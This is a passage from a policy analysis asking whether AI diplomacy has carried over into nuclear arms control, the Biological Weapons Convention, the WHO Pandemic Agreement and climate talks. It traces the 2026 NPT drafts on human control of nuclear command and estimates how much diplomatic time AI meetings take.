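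The opposition looks odd, because four of the five had already endorsed human control in some form. One likely reason is that NC3 covers much more than the final decision. The 2022 paper also covered more than that decision, but it let the three governments judge which actions were critical. A resolution drafted by Mexico would have given other countries more grounds to question that judgement. The nuclear powers may not have wanted others to define a principle they were willing to state themselves.

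### The AI paragraph in the 2026 drafts

The prospects for a shared text improved slightly just before the conference, when Russia wrote in its national report to the NPT members that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". All five nuclear-weapon states had then endorsed some version of this principle. strategicsimplicity had not seen Russia say this before and hoped that AI might become an area of agreement. As the conference opened, a news report carried by SpaceWar suggested that AI could be a prominent issue.

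The conference president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, issued a first draft of the final document and four revisions. The table traces the passage on AI through these drafts. Its sources are the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Arms Control Association's reports, and Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*.

| Draft | Wording on AI and human control |
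|---|---|
| First draft | Human control over nuclear weapons, and measures against risks from emerging technologies, such as interference in command and control |
| First revision, 13 May | Adds "in particular artificial intelligence" to the risks |
| Second revision, 17 May | "Full and effective maintenance at all times of human control", and measures to reduce AI risks |
| Third revision, 21 May | No mention of human control; "discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" appears in a list of ways to reduce risk |
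| Final draft, 22 May | Keeps the reference to discussions on risks and benefits |

The early wording had broad support, including from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, and from Mexico, Indonesia, Switzerland and South Korea. Cambodia said that no government could delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that some states thought the first draft did too little about AI in nuclear command and wanted it to explicitly require nuclear-weapon states to keep human control over decisions on use. The wording on AI therefore grew more specific over the first three versions, but the third revision removed nearly all of it.

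South Korea's support may be a small sign of spillover from AI diplomacy. It had hosted the 2024 summit on military AI, where the resulting document also called for human control over nuclear weapons, so its diplomats had already defended the idea in another forum. Mexico and the Non-Aligned Movement had more obvious reasons to support the text, since they had been demanding limits on nuclear weapons for decades.

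### Who had it removed?

Accounts differ on who opposed the wording. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, wrote for InDepthNews (2026) that Russia alone had opposed the language on AI in nuclear command. Sethi and Samudra report that the text was dropped after Russia called the reference unnecessary, but they also blame the nuclear-armed states as a group, and think those states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. Elbahtimy wrote that the deletion would ease objections from "states reluctant to commit to binding constraints on military AI", without naming any.

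The public record doesn't settle the matter, because in the last week some members had the plenary meetings closed. Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) could report the discussion only up to paragraph 14, and the passage on AI was at about paragraph 60. Russia's objection is well documented, but none of these accounts names another country that objected. The other nuclear powers may have been glad to let Russia object for them, since they opposed Mexico's resolution. The claim about a bargaining chip is more speculative, because nobody has described an offer to trade it.

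Rauf's article also dates the deletion to the final draft of 22 May. The correct date is almost certainly 21 May, because Elbahtimy compared the second and third revisions on the day the third appeared and found the wording already gone. In that revision, the president cut the document from 93 operative paragraphs, which set out what members should do, to 45, and a paragraph with one determined opponent was easy to drop.

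Russia's objection is hard to reconcile with its own report, unless Moscow distinguishes between describing its policy and accepting a commitment to other countries. The report supports this reading, because in it Russia said that it would not pursue measures to reduce nuclear risk through the group of five, and that such measures could achieve little while relations were so bad. According to Jake Sullivan, Russia had also opposed similar language before 2024. A government can quietly change its own report, but other countries would quote the wording of a consensus document back to it at every later review.

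### Why the conference failed

The conference opened two months after the United States and Israel had begun their second war against Iran in less than a year. On the first day, the US delegation objected to Iran's nomination as one of the conference's 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. By the last day, the argument had narrowed to a line in the final draft saying that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the US delegation insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and also objected that the conference president had removed an earlier passage about attacks on its nuclear facilities.

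Viet, the conference president, decided not to put the document forward. He told reporters that "no one blocked consensus" because he had already seen that there was none. He called the line on Iran "a very important reason" but said other sections had difficulties too. Russia had objected to paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on safety at the Zaporizhzhia plant, and removing them upset Japan, South Korea and several European countries. Elbahtimy (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that Viet had also deleted a paragraph on basing nuclear weapons in allied countries. Settling the dispute over Iran might therefore not have produced consensus.

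AI didn't cause the failure, because the president had removed the contested wording on AI the day before. Agreement on AI couldn't have prevented it either. Iran belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, which supported human control, and the United States had promised human control in 2022. Iran and the United States mattered most on the last day, and they were closer on AI than on almost any other subject, but this gave them nothing to trade over bombed nuclear sites or uranium.

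Supporters also could not easily have rescued the human-control text on its own. On the last day, the United States proposed separately adopting seven paragraphs from the failed document on improving the review process. Japan agreed, but Russia and China refused, and China's delegate called it a "selective approach". Any attempt to save a paragraph on AI would probably have met the same objection, even if Russia had accepted the wording.

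### What the five have done among themselves

The P5 process has produced one widely quoted statement in recent years, the January 2022 declaration against nuclear war, which didn't mention AI. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. The United States, Russia and China then coordinated the process in turn, but the five countries do not appear to have agreed on any text about human control during that time. When strategicsimplicity reviewed the five countries' statements in April 2026, they consisted of one by the three Western powers, one by the United States and China, and the new passage in Russia's report.

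Combining these into one sentence should be among the easiest steps for the five, since none would have to change its declared policy. But they would first have to agree to discuss it, and they have been arguing about the purpose of their talks. The United States wants all five to hold talks on "strategic stability" and arms control. Sun Xiaobo, China's director-general for disarmament, told the conference that this was an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others, and that China had "no interest" in it. (Russia's total stockpile is slightly larger than America's.) The Arms Control Association found it unclear how the American proposal would differ from the "underperforming" P5 process.

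Better relations between the American and Chinese presidents didn't help much. Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 May, in the middle of the conference. On the flight home, Trump said they had discussed "denuclearization" but that he didn't want to say anybody had committed to anything. In New York, also on 14 May, China objected to a draft paragraph asking the nuclear-weapon states to bring more countries into arms control.

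France told the conference that it would focus on reducing strategic risks in the next P5 discussions, and Britain supported the process. Human control would fit that agenda. But Russia has ruled out pursuing such measures through the P5, and the dialogue promised in Shenzhen leaves out France and Britain. If Moscow and Beijing now prefer to talk to Washington without them, the P5 process could lose what little influence it has. The war in Ukraine and Trump's preference for talks among the three largest powers would have contributed more to that loss than AI.

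### How much of the agenda does AI take up?

NPT reviews already have more business than they can finish, so even a worthwhile new subject could take time from older ones. The drafts allow a rough estimate of how much time AI took. In the second revision, one of the 93 operative paragraphs, or about 1%, dealt with human control and AI. Two three-hour meetings a day for four weeks come to about 120 hours, so an even split among the paragraphs would have given AI a little over an hour. A disputed paragraph takes longer, but even five times the average would have been only about one day of meetings.

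The speeches suggest a larger but still modest share. The 2 May issue of Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) summarises the opening debate and lists the countries that raised each subject. The table counts the states named individually in that issue and leaves out statements by groups.

| Subject in the opening debate | States named |
|---|---:|
| Ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear tests | 63 |
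| Concern about the modernisation of nuclear arsenals | 43 |
| Keeping weapons of mass destruction out of the Middle East | 43 |
| Support for measures to reduce nuclear risk | 32 |
| Concern about emerging technologies, including AI | 19 |

The newsletter isn't presented as complete, so these numbers are only a guide to relative attention. A country that mentions AI may also give it only two sentences in a ten-minute speech. AI got a little more attention outside the main meetings. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states, submitted a working paper on emerging technologies, and Princeton University researchers held a lunchtime event on the subject.

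Delegates spent most of the time on older disputes. On the afternoon of 18 May, they spent nearly three and a half hours on the second revision, starting at the twelfth paragraph of its preamble. A transcript in the United Nations' *Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2026) shows them arguing at length about whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy should be "in conformity with" all of the treaty or only some of its articles. According to Elbahtimy's *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026), they still hadn't finished the preamble after two full sessions.

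AI may burden a small delegation more, because its only disarmament diplomat has to learn enough about machine learning to judge a draft. But the human-control text was short, and countries could support it through the Non-Aligned Movement or another group without writing anything themselves. There is no sign that AI pushed an important nuclear subject off the agenda in 2026.

### Has AI become a substitute for disarmament?

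Most governments want nuclear disarmament and, until then, measures to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Governments disagree about whether nuclear powers use risk reduction to put off disarmament.

The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) objected when the president changed "nuclear risk reduction", which early drafts had treated as a step towards eliminating nuclear weapons, to "strategic risk reduction". In its view, this "opened the door for more conditionalities", because nuclear powers could say they would disarm only once the strategic situation had improved. Nuclear powers reply that they can't ignore that situation. France and Russia complained that calls for urgent action "disconnect disarmament efforts from the strategic context".

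The drafts moved in the direction the coalition feared. The United Nations comparison shows that the final version put more emphasis on dialogue, crisis communications and other measures to reduce risk, and dropped earlier wording on the urgency of disarmament, pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, and replacing New START. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove such specific commitments, despite their other disagreements.

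The promise of human control was cut along with much of the disarmament language. If those states had been using AI as a substitute for disarmament, that promise should have stayed in, because it was one of the easiest for them to make and they could have presented it as progress. Even the risk-reduction section became much weaker. The second revision had urged the nuclear-weapon states to agree on measures to prevent nuclear war and had listed some, such as keeping weapons at the lowest feasible level of alert. The third asked them only to "explore voluntary measures".

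The countries pushing hardest for human control were mostly those pushing hardest for disarmament. The African Group, the Non-Aligned Movement and the Arab Group all asked for human control only as a safeguard until nuclear weapons were completely eliminated, so accepting it wouldn't have weakened their case against the weapons.

The suspicion that AI commitments substitute for disarmament is more plausible when nuclear powers choose the wording. The 2022 paper presented human control as one of several practices of responsible nuclear-weapon states. Nepal told the 2026 conference that notions such as "responsible possession" perpetuate "a dangerous nuclear status quo". A promise of human control can make an arsenal sound safer without making it smaller. The same worry applies to the 2024 human-control statement, which the United States and China made while their arms control talks were suspended.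 But AI didn't cause disarmament to stall. The US-China talks had stopped over Taiwan, and New START expired because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on what should follow it. AI gave the nuclear powers something else to discuss after disarmament had stalled.

### Does AI give nuclear and non-nuclear states something to agree on?

Few ideas about nuclear weapons appeal as widely as human control. The text had support from both Mexico, which belongs to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and South Korea, which relies on American nuclear weapons for protection. Given the statements by the five nuclear-weapon states as well, hardly any government openly defends letting a machine start a nuclear war.

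Governments agree less than they seem to, because they mean different things by human control. Members and signatories of the ban treaty asked for "full human control and oversight" of command, control and communications, and of the missiles and aircraft that deliver the weapons. That might oblige a country to limit the software that analyses its radar signals, whereas the narrower principle that China accepted in 2024 would not. Consensus wording could hide this difference only until someone asked what it required.

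The draft's third revision would also have set aside a session at each review conference for members to question each nuclear-weapon state about its national report, with the UN secretariat collecting questions in advance. Other governments might then have asked Russia what "decisive human involvement" covers, or asked the United States which actions it considers critical. They would have learnt more from a detailed answer than from another statement of the principle, and a refusal would also have been informative.

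The nuclear powers had been reluctant to accept such sessions. The final draft kept a weaker version that moved the discussions from open meetings to private ones, according to InDepthNews, but the document failed, so the members didn't get even that. They can try again at the next preparatory meeting in 2028, but the next review conference isn't until 2031, and military uses of AI will have changed a great deal by then.

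## Has AI diplomacy carried over to pandemic and climate cooperation?

AI diplomats have a more practical reason to involve biosecurity officials than nuclear officials, because testing an AI model for biological dangers requires biologists. So far, AI has brought more attention to the Biological Weapons Convention but has not led to any new commitment under it. AI talks have had no visible effect on the WHO's Pandemic Agreement or on governments' pledges to cut emissions.

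### Why AI talks lead to biology

AI could help with a biological attack in two ways. A chatbot could coach someone with little training through laboratory work that normally takes years to learn, and specialised models can design new genetic sequences. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used a model trained on genomes to design about 300 versions of a virus that infects bacteria, and sixteen worked when the team made them. These viruses can't infect people, and the model's developers had kept viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but the experiment showed that AI can design a whole working virus.

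When a government learns that an AI model can help with dangerous biological work, it has to tell the people who regulate laboratories and companies that make custom DNA. This is functional spillover, but it mainly involves officials who work on biological weapons and laboratory security. The hardest questions in pandemic diplomacy, such as who gets vaccines, have little to do with AI.

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He thought the dangers were too serious to leave to economic and technology ministries, where the US–China talks had just put them. Three weeks earlier, in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) had called proposals for such an agreement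 "disconnected from reality".

A ban would add less than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already covers biological weapons however a state designs them. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that the convention prohibits all relevant materials and technologies unless a state holds them for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A 2004 Security Council resolution also requires governments to keep such weapons away from non-state groups. A new agreement would be useful mainly if it required governments to take specific steps, such as making companies test their models or DNA makers screen their customers.

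### What the AI summits said about biological misuse

At Bletchley Park in 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, said they were especially concerned about the misuse of AI in cybersecurity and biotechnology. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers warned more specifically that advanced models might help non-state groups develop or use chemical and biological weapons, and said that countries should act consistently with the treaties banning them. China attended but didn't sign the ministers' statement. AI companies separately promised to define the risks they would consider intolerable.

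The summits then moved away from the subject. The Paris statement of February 2025 was mostly about access to AI, jobs and sustainability, and the New Delhi summit a year later put development first. So governments dropped the most promising link to another catastrophic risk as the technical evidence for it was getting stronger.

That evidence appears in the International AI Safety Report, commissioned by governments at Bletchley and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its February 2026 edition noted that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report makes no policy recommendations, which helps scientists from many countries agree on it. Diplomats who work on biological weapons can use its findings but don't have to.

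The most likely place to find a commitment that resulted from AI diplomacy is a scientific committee that members of the Biological Weapons Convention are negotiating. Up to 25 experts would review new developments in biology, and they would almost certainly have to consider AI. But the members proposed a science review at their 2022 conference, a year before the Bletchley AI summit, so the AI summits can't have inspired the idea. Worry about AI may still help its supporters now.

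### Trump's offer to verify the ban

The most concrete attempt to connect AI with biological weapons diplomacy came from Donald Trump. He told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI ...". He spent less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech on biological weapons, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), and the White House published no plan.

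Specialists were surprised because the United States had ended the last serious attempt to verify the treaty. In 2001, it refused to support a verification protocol that governments had spent years negotiating, and discussion has been largely stagnant since (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Some experts doubt that true verification is possible. The equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon, so an inspector may see nothing wrong in a laboratory that is breaking the treaty. The Soviet Union hid much of its weapons programme in civilian institutes for this reason.

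AI might help inspectors decide where to look. Governments would declare their laboratories and production plants, and software would compare the declarations with scientific papers, equipment orders and other records. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 10,000 laboratories hide weapons work, and that the software flags 90% of those 10 and 1% of the rest. It would flag 9 laboratories that hide weapons work and about 100 that don't. Inspectors would have about 109 places to visit instead of 10,000, but more than nine in ten of the flags would be wrong, and the software would miss one real programme. No government would accept an accusation on that basis without an inspection, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

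Governments would also have to trust the system. Guthrie (2025), whose daily reports cover the treaty's meetings, asked whether countries might train it on classified information that could then leak, and whether anyone would believe its conclusions without knowing how it reached them. An American system would face both problems in Russia and China.

The first reactions were nevertheless encouraging. Russia called the proposal "brilliant", despite its years of false claims about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine. In November, China published a policy paper advocating a legally binding protocol with effective verification, but did not promise to use AI. Fluegel advised diplomats to treat the speech as a political opportunity and not to argue over the technology. He suggested offering Trump smaller projects, such as AI tools to help poorer countries fill in the treaty's voluntary reports,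 and presenting them as exports of American technology. But by early December, he could find no further action from Washington and thought the opportunity was fading.

The proposal probably didn't come from AI diplomacy. The United States and China had held no official AI talks since May 2024, and the prepared text of Trump's speech blamed the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas". The Trench reports a rumour in Geneva that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had pressed for the passage late in the drafting. Two months before the speech, Kennedy had joined the secretary of state in rejecting changes to the WHO's rules on outbreaks. So if the rumour is true, the proposal came from suspicion about how COVID-19 began, not a new interest in global health institutions. AI was the proposed tool, and may have made an old subject attractive to the president.

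### What followed in Geneva

When the treaty's members met in Geneva that December, the United States submitted no working paper on Trump's idea. It instead held a lunchtime event on 15 December. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three discussion questions, and the first was "What exactly is AI?"

Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told the audience that AI could help countries compile their reports, spot worrying research, detect an attack early and screen DNA orders. He didn't raise verification until his last paragraph, and he didn't connect it with AI. Officials from the departments of war, health and energy described other possible uses. When a campaigner asked how anyone would establish that AI-assisted verification worked, the speakers avoided the question.

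The Trench considered the event a dud, but Guthrie took DiNanno's presence as a sign of high-level political attention. The Trench's writer could remember only three other visits at that level in 29 years, although those officials had all addressed the members in the meeting itself rather than over lunch. AI attracted a senior official to a neglected treaty, but he brought nothing for the other governments to negotiate.

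Russia's praise didn't lead to much either. On the day of the American event, Russia repeated its objections to the rules for observers at the members' annual meeting. The meeting was due to last three days but closed that evening without any substantive discussion.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) were already negotiating verification in a working group they had created in 2022. The group has to agree by consensus on a report covering seven topics, including scientific advice, help for poorer countries, and compliance. One recommendation would create another group that would meet 20 days a year to work out verification measures. The treaty's secretariat estimated that this would cost about $600,000 a year, roughly 30% of the BWC's budget. Many governments supported creating the new group in August 2025, a month before Trump's speech.

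The table shows the group's progress alongside appearances of AI. Its sources are Guthrie, CBW Events' account of the February session, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The United Nations also listed a lunchtime event, *BWC Industry and AI*, during the February session.

| Date | AI | Working group's report |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | — | Wide support for a new group on verification |
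| September 2025 | Trump's speech | — |
| December 2025 | US event, but no working paper | About half of the text agreed |
| February 2026 | Event on industry and AI | 75% agreed, formally or informally |
| August 2026 | Chair mentions viruses designed by AI | 93.5% agreed, formally or informally |

Trump's speech may have made it easier for American diplomats to accept a group on verification, but their detailed positions remained cautious. In February, they proposed limiting the group's verification work to Articles I and II of the treaty, which ban biological weapons and require countries to destroy any they have. Many other delegations wanted a wider scope. In August, the Americans questioned references to "legally binding" measures, an issue that had divided the members for decades. These positions do not seem to amount to an international effort to enforce the treaty.

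A dispute over a code of conduct for scientists reveals more about relations with China. Researchers at Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University helped develop the code, known as the Tianjin guidelines, and the United States advocated endorsing it in 2022. By December 2025, the American delegation would no longer accept a text that endorsed the guidelines without mentioning any others. In August 2026, it proposed deleting the sentence on them, and China said that "acknowledge" was the weakest verb it could accept. By then, Trump and Xi had promised to communicate better about AI risks, and they announced their AI dialogue a month later, yet their governments were retreating from a small piece of existing biosecurity cooperation.

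AI featured more in speeches than in the text. The working group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August session by warning that the convergence of AI and biology was "creating new security challenges". The delegates then spent the week on who may pay into an assistance fund, who should choose scientific experts, and when countries may refuse to export biological equipment. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also singled out export controls as deeply contested. Agreement among governments that AI is dangerous doesn't make any of these disputes easier to resolve. Fear of AI could make the export dispute harder, because it gives exporters another reason to withhold technology that poorer countries want.

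The final session opened on 7 December 2026. UNODA's *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention* lists six hours of meetings a day for five days, which gives the delegates 30 hours to resolve issues left unsettled after four years. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told them by video that AI was raising the risk of biological weapons spreading and that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

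Even the agreed text is provisional, and delegates can abandon all of it if they can't accept the whole report. If they do accept it, a review conference in 2027 still has to act on it. In August, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

If the group succeeds, AI will have helped a little by adding urgency. The 2022 mandate and the approaching deadline are better explanations, since they account for the seven topics, the timetable and most of the compromises. Iran and Russia, which have raised the main objections, agreed a week before the August session to cooperate more closely on the treaty. Neither is part of the US–China AI dialogue, so even if it went very well, it would give Washington and Beijing little direct influence over them.

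The two presidents don't appear to have taken up the subject either, although on the day they met in Washington in September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged them to start work on AI and biological weapons.

### The Pandemic Agreement kept its own timetable

Most pandemics begin naturally, and the main new agreement on them grew out of COVID-19 rather than AI diplomacy. WHO members decided to negotiate the Pandemic Agreement in December 2021, almost two years before the Bletchley AI summit. They missed their May 2024 deadline and adopted the agreement in May 2025.

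The missed deadline fell in the same month as the first official US–China talks on AI and the Seoul summit, but the dispute that held up the negotiators was much older. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing samples of bird flu with the WHO because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. The WHO's members reached a compromise on influenza in 2011, but not on other diseases. Developing countries came to the pandemic talks wanting guaranteed vaccines in return for samples, while countries with large drug companies resisted strict obligations.

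The agreement of 2025 settled part of this. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give the WHO access to 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests as they made them, at least half of it as donations. The members left the rules for the exchange to an annex, which they aimed to finish by May 2026, but they missed that date as well. The delay holds up the whole agreement, because countries can't sign it until the members adopt the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it.

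AI diplomacy doesn't appear to have changed the terms or timing of the pandemic agreement. The negotiators needed a division of vaccines that both sides would accept, and AI diplomacy couldn't provide one. The United States also had no concessions to trade, because Trump told American officials to stop negotiating the agreement when he ordered the country's withdrawal from the WHO.

The annex touches on AI only because it has to deal with genetic sequences as well as physical samples, and those sequences can train AI models that design proteins or viruses. Requiring people to identify themselves before downloading sequences could help poorer countries claim a share of the benefits and help governments trace misuse, but it could also slow down scientists in an outbreak. Health negotiators and AI safety officials therefore have a practical reason to consult each other about access to sequences,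 though they have very little reason to do so on the rest of the agreement.

### AI at the climate conferences

Electricity is the most obvious subject that AI and climate talks share. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected that consumption to more than double by 2030. But each government can manage the electricity demand of its own data centres by setting planning rules and building power stations.

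At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, France and two UN agencies launched a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, which companies and 11 countries joined. The members agreed to work on measuring and reducing AI's environmental effects but did not commit to emissions targets. The United States refused to sign the summit's main statement, which also called for AI to be sustainable.

That November, the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, produced two more initiatives. The Green Digital Action Hub is meant to share expertise on digital technology and climate, and the AI Climate Institute is meant to train people in developing countries to use AI in climate work. Both could be useful, for example by giving farmers better rain forecasts, whether or not AI diplomacy helped create them. But the Brazilian hosts presented them among the conference's voluntary projects, and neither changed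 any country's duty to cut emissions or pay for adaptation. Countries in Belém bargained hardest over fossil fuels and money for poorer countries.

These projects also have roots in climate and telecommunications diplomacy. The UN climate convention's technology bodies had been promoting AI for climate work since 2023, and the UN's telecommunications agency had gathered support for a declaration on "green digital action" at the 2024 climate conference in Baku. The projects' backers mostly want to expand the use of AI, whereas the US–China talks are about preventing accidents and misuse, so there is little connection between the two even though both concern AI.

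The next climate conference, in Antalya, Turkey, was due to end on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Unlike Obama and Xi in 2014, they don't appear to have used their summit to help the climate negotiators.

### Did Washington decide each policy separately?

The American withdrawals from the WHO and the Paris Agreement took effect on 22 and 27 January 2026. Trump had ordered both a year earlier, before his government had begun any AI talks with China, so AI diplomacy can't have caused those orders. In early January 2026, he also announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention. The AI dialogue agreed in September 2026 hasn't reversed the two earlier orders.

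The US government has taken much the same approach to AI at the UN. The day after Trump offered to enforce the BWC, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected international bodies' attempts to govern AI centrally. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. It has also pursued health cooperation through deals with individual countries, including to seek access to disease samples. Washington's choices therefore depend more on whether it can bargain directly than on whether the subject is AI, disease or climate.

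The BWC fits this pattern less well, because the United States has stayed in it and Trump promised to strengthen it. But the treaty has no inspectors and only a tiny secretariat, so membership requires little American money and puts few limits on what the United States can do. American objections to binding measures would keep those demands low.

Separate decision-making explains China's behaviour less directly, since China belongs to all three institutions and also takes part in the AI talks. Carry-over would mean a Chinese concession on disease or emissions that China had refused before those talks, and no such concession is visible. China's support for a verification protocol concerns the treaty as a whole and doesn't depend on American cooperation over AI.

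The evidence is strongest for the BWC, where daily reports cover the open meetings, although delegates did much of August's bargaining in private. For pandemics and climate, the evidence consists mainly of published agreements, announcements and dates, without detailed testimony from negotiators, and it includes little about what delegates did on AI in Antalya. A new treaty obligation or a large fund would be much harder to miss than a small borrowed idea or a helpful contact, which could easily have gone unnoticed.

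AI has had a clearer effect on biosecurity work inside the United States. In August 2026, the Trump administration was reviving this work years after cutting the departments responsible for it, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*. The revival came from growing fears that AI could enable an attack, not from an agreement with another government. It could still matter for diplomacy, because a government without biosecurity staff would have nobody to send to Geneva, or to put on the AI incident channel if a model helped someone make a pathogen.

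## Does AI take summit time and diplomats away from other risks?

The main international meetings on AI since 2023 have taken up about 19 days, slightly less than one four-week NPT review conference. There is little evidence that these meetings have pushed nuclear, pandemic or climate risk off summit agendas. Small countries probably lose the most, because they have to staff AI meetings with people who already cover other subjects, but their losses are the hardest to measure.

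### Why attention is scarce

G7 leaders usually hold one summit a year, lasting two or three days. Their officials negotiate communiqués line by line, so every extra subject needs someone to draft text, clear it with other ministries and defend it. A large foreign ministry can hire more people for this, but a small country may have a single diplomat in Geneva who covers health, disarmament and technology and has to choose when two meetings clash.

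The political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner argued in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that a government's specialist offices can work on many problems at once, but a president or cabinet can deal seriously with only a few. Leaders therefore neglect most problems for long periods and then turn to one abruptly. If they are right, a new subject such as AI should compete first for leaders' time, and would take specialists' time only if ministries reassigned them.

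Attention to a subject also rises and falls. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". First, experts worry about a problem that most people haven't noticed. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who are also confident that someone can fix the problem. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost. Their interest then fades, often because another problem has begun to alarm them. Finally, the problem receives less attention than at its peak, though usually more than before the cycle began. Offices and programmes created during the alarm tend to survive it. If AI follows this pattern, it will compete with other risks for leaders' time only for a while, but its new institutions will need staff for much longer.

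Psychologists' related "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people who become more worried about one threat worry less about others. COVID-19 offered a natural test because it was a new threat that suddenly reached nearly every country. *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) found that as people gave more attention to the pandemic, they gave less to climate change but did not become less worried about the climate. British surveys similarly showed little decline in concern about the climate between April 2019 and June 2020.

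Evidence from Twitter fits the original hypothesis better. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025), found that those tweets expressed less fear and anxiety during COVID-19 surges. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years. People who tweet about the climate aren't typical of the public, let alone of diplomats, so the safest conclusion is that a crisis can draw attention away from other problems for a year or two without changing what people care about.

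Summit texts from 2020 show how much a crisis can displace other topics. Development's share of the words in G7 communiqués fell from 38% in 2019 to 2% in 2020, then recovered to 17% in 2021, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7 France* (2026). The number of countries mentioning digital issues at the UN General Assembly had been rising every year but fell in 2020, when leaders spoke almost exclusively about the pandemic (eTrade for all's *UNGA 77 in brief*). AI hasn't yet displaced other topics on that scale.

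### The meetings AI has added

The table lists the main AI meetings since 2023 and the next two planned. It leaves out preparatory meetings, the bilateral US–China talks and older events that now deal with AI. The figures for the first three AI summits come from *India AI Impact Summit 2026*. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) gives the length of the fourth, and *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (CADE, 2026) gives the number of endorsements.

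| Meeting | Date | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI conference, The Hague | 15–16 February 2023 | About 80 governments |
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | About 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit | 21–22 May 2024 | 27 countries |
| Military AI conference, Seoul | 9–10 September 2024 | More than 90 countries |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | More than 100 countries |
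| Military AI conference, A Coruña | 4–5 February 2026 | 85 countries |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | Five days in February 2026 | More than 90 countries and organisations endorsed the declaration |
| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | 163 countries |
| UN Global Dialogue, New York | May 2027 | Planned |
| AI summit, Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 | Planned |

The Global Dialogue was the largest UN meeting on the list. It drew more than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026). IISD (2026), a Canadian research institute on sustainable development, reported that the UN's new scientific panel on AI presented its findings there and that two older technology conferences followed in the same week. The panel uses very little diplomatic time because its 40 members are experts who serve in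 a personal capacity.

The 19 days exclude preparation, which can take officials months. But other subjects need preparation too, and they have far more meetings. The annual UN climate conference alone lasts about two weeks. AI has added to an overloaded diplomatic calendar, but it didn't cause the overload. In 2024, the UN supported some 27,000 meetings, and the following year Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the number of meetings and reports was pushing the organisation to breaking point.

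The AI summits have also taken almost no time from the presidents who matter most for nuclear risk. Neither Trump nor Xi has attended one. They discuss AI when they meet for other reasons, as in Shenzhen.

AI meetings that coincide with important moments in other negotiations don't necessarily harm them. The Seoul AI summit took place in May 2024, during the last scheduled week of talks on the WHO's Pandemic Agreement, and those talks ended without a deal. But technology ministers went to Seoul while health officials negotiated in Geneva, and the leaders held their part of the summit by video. The military AI conference in A Coruña closed on 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, but the United States and Russia had no draft successor treaty for diplomats to finish.

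### Has AI replaced climate and health in G7 texts?

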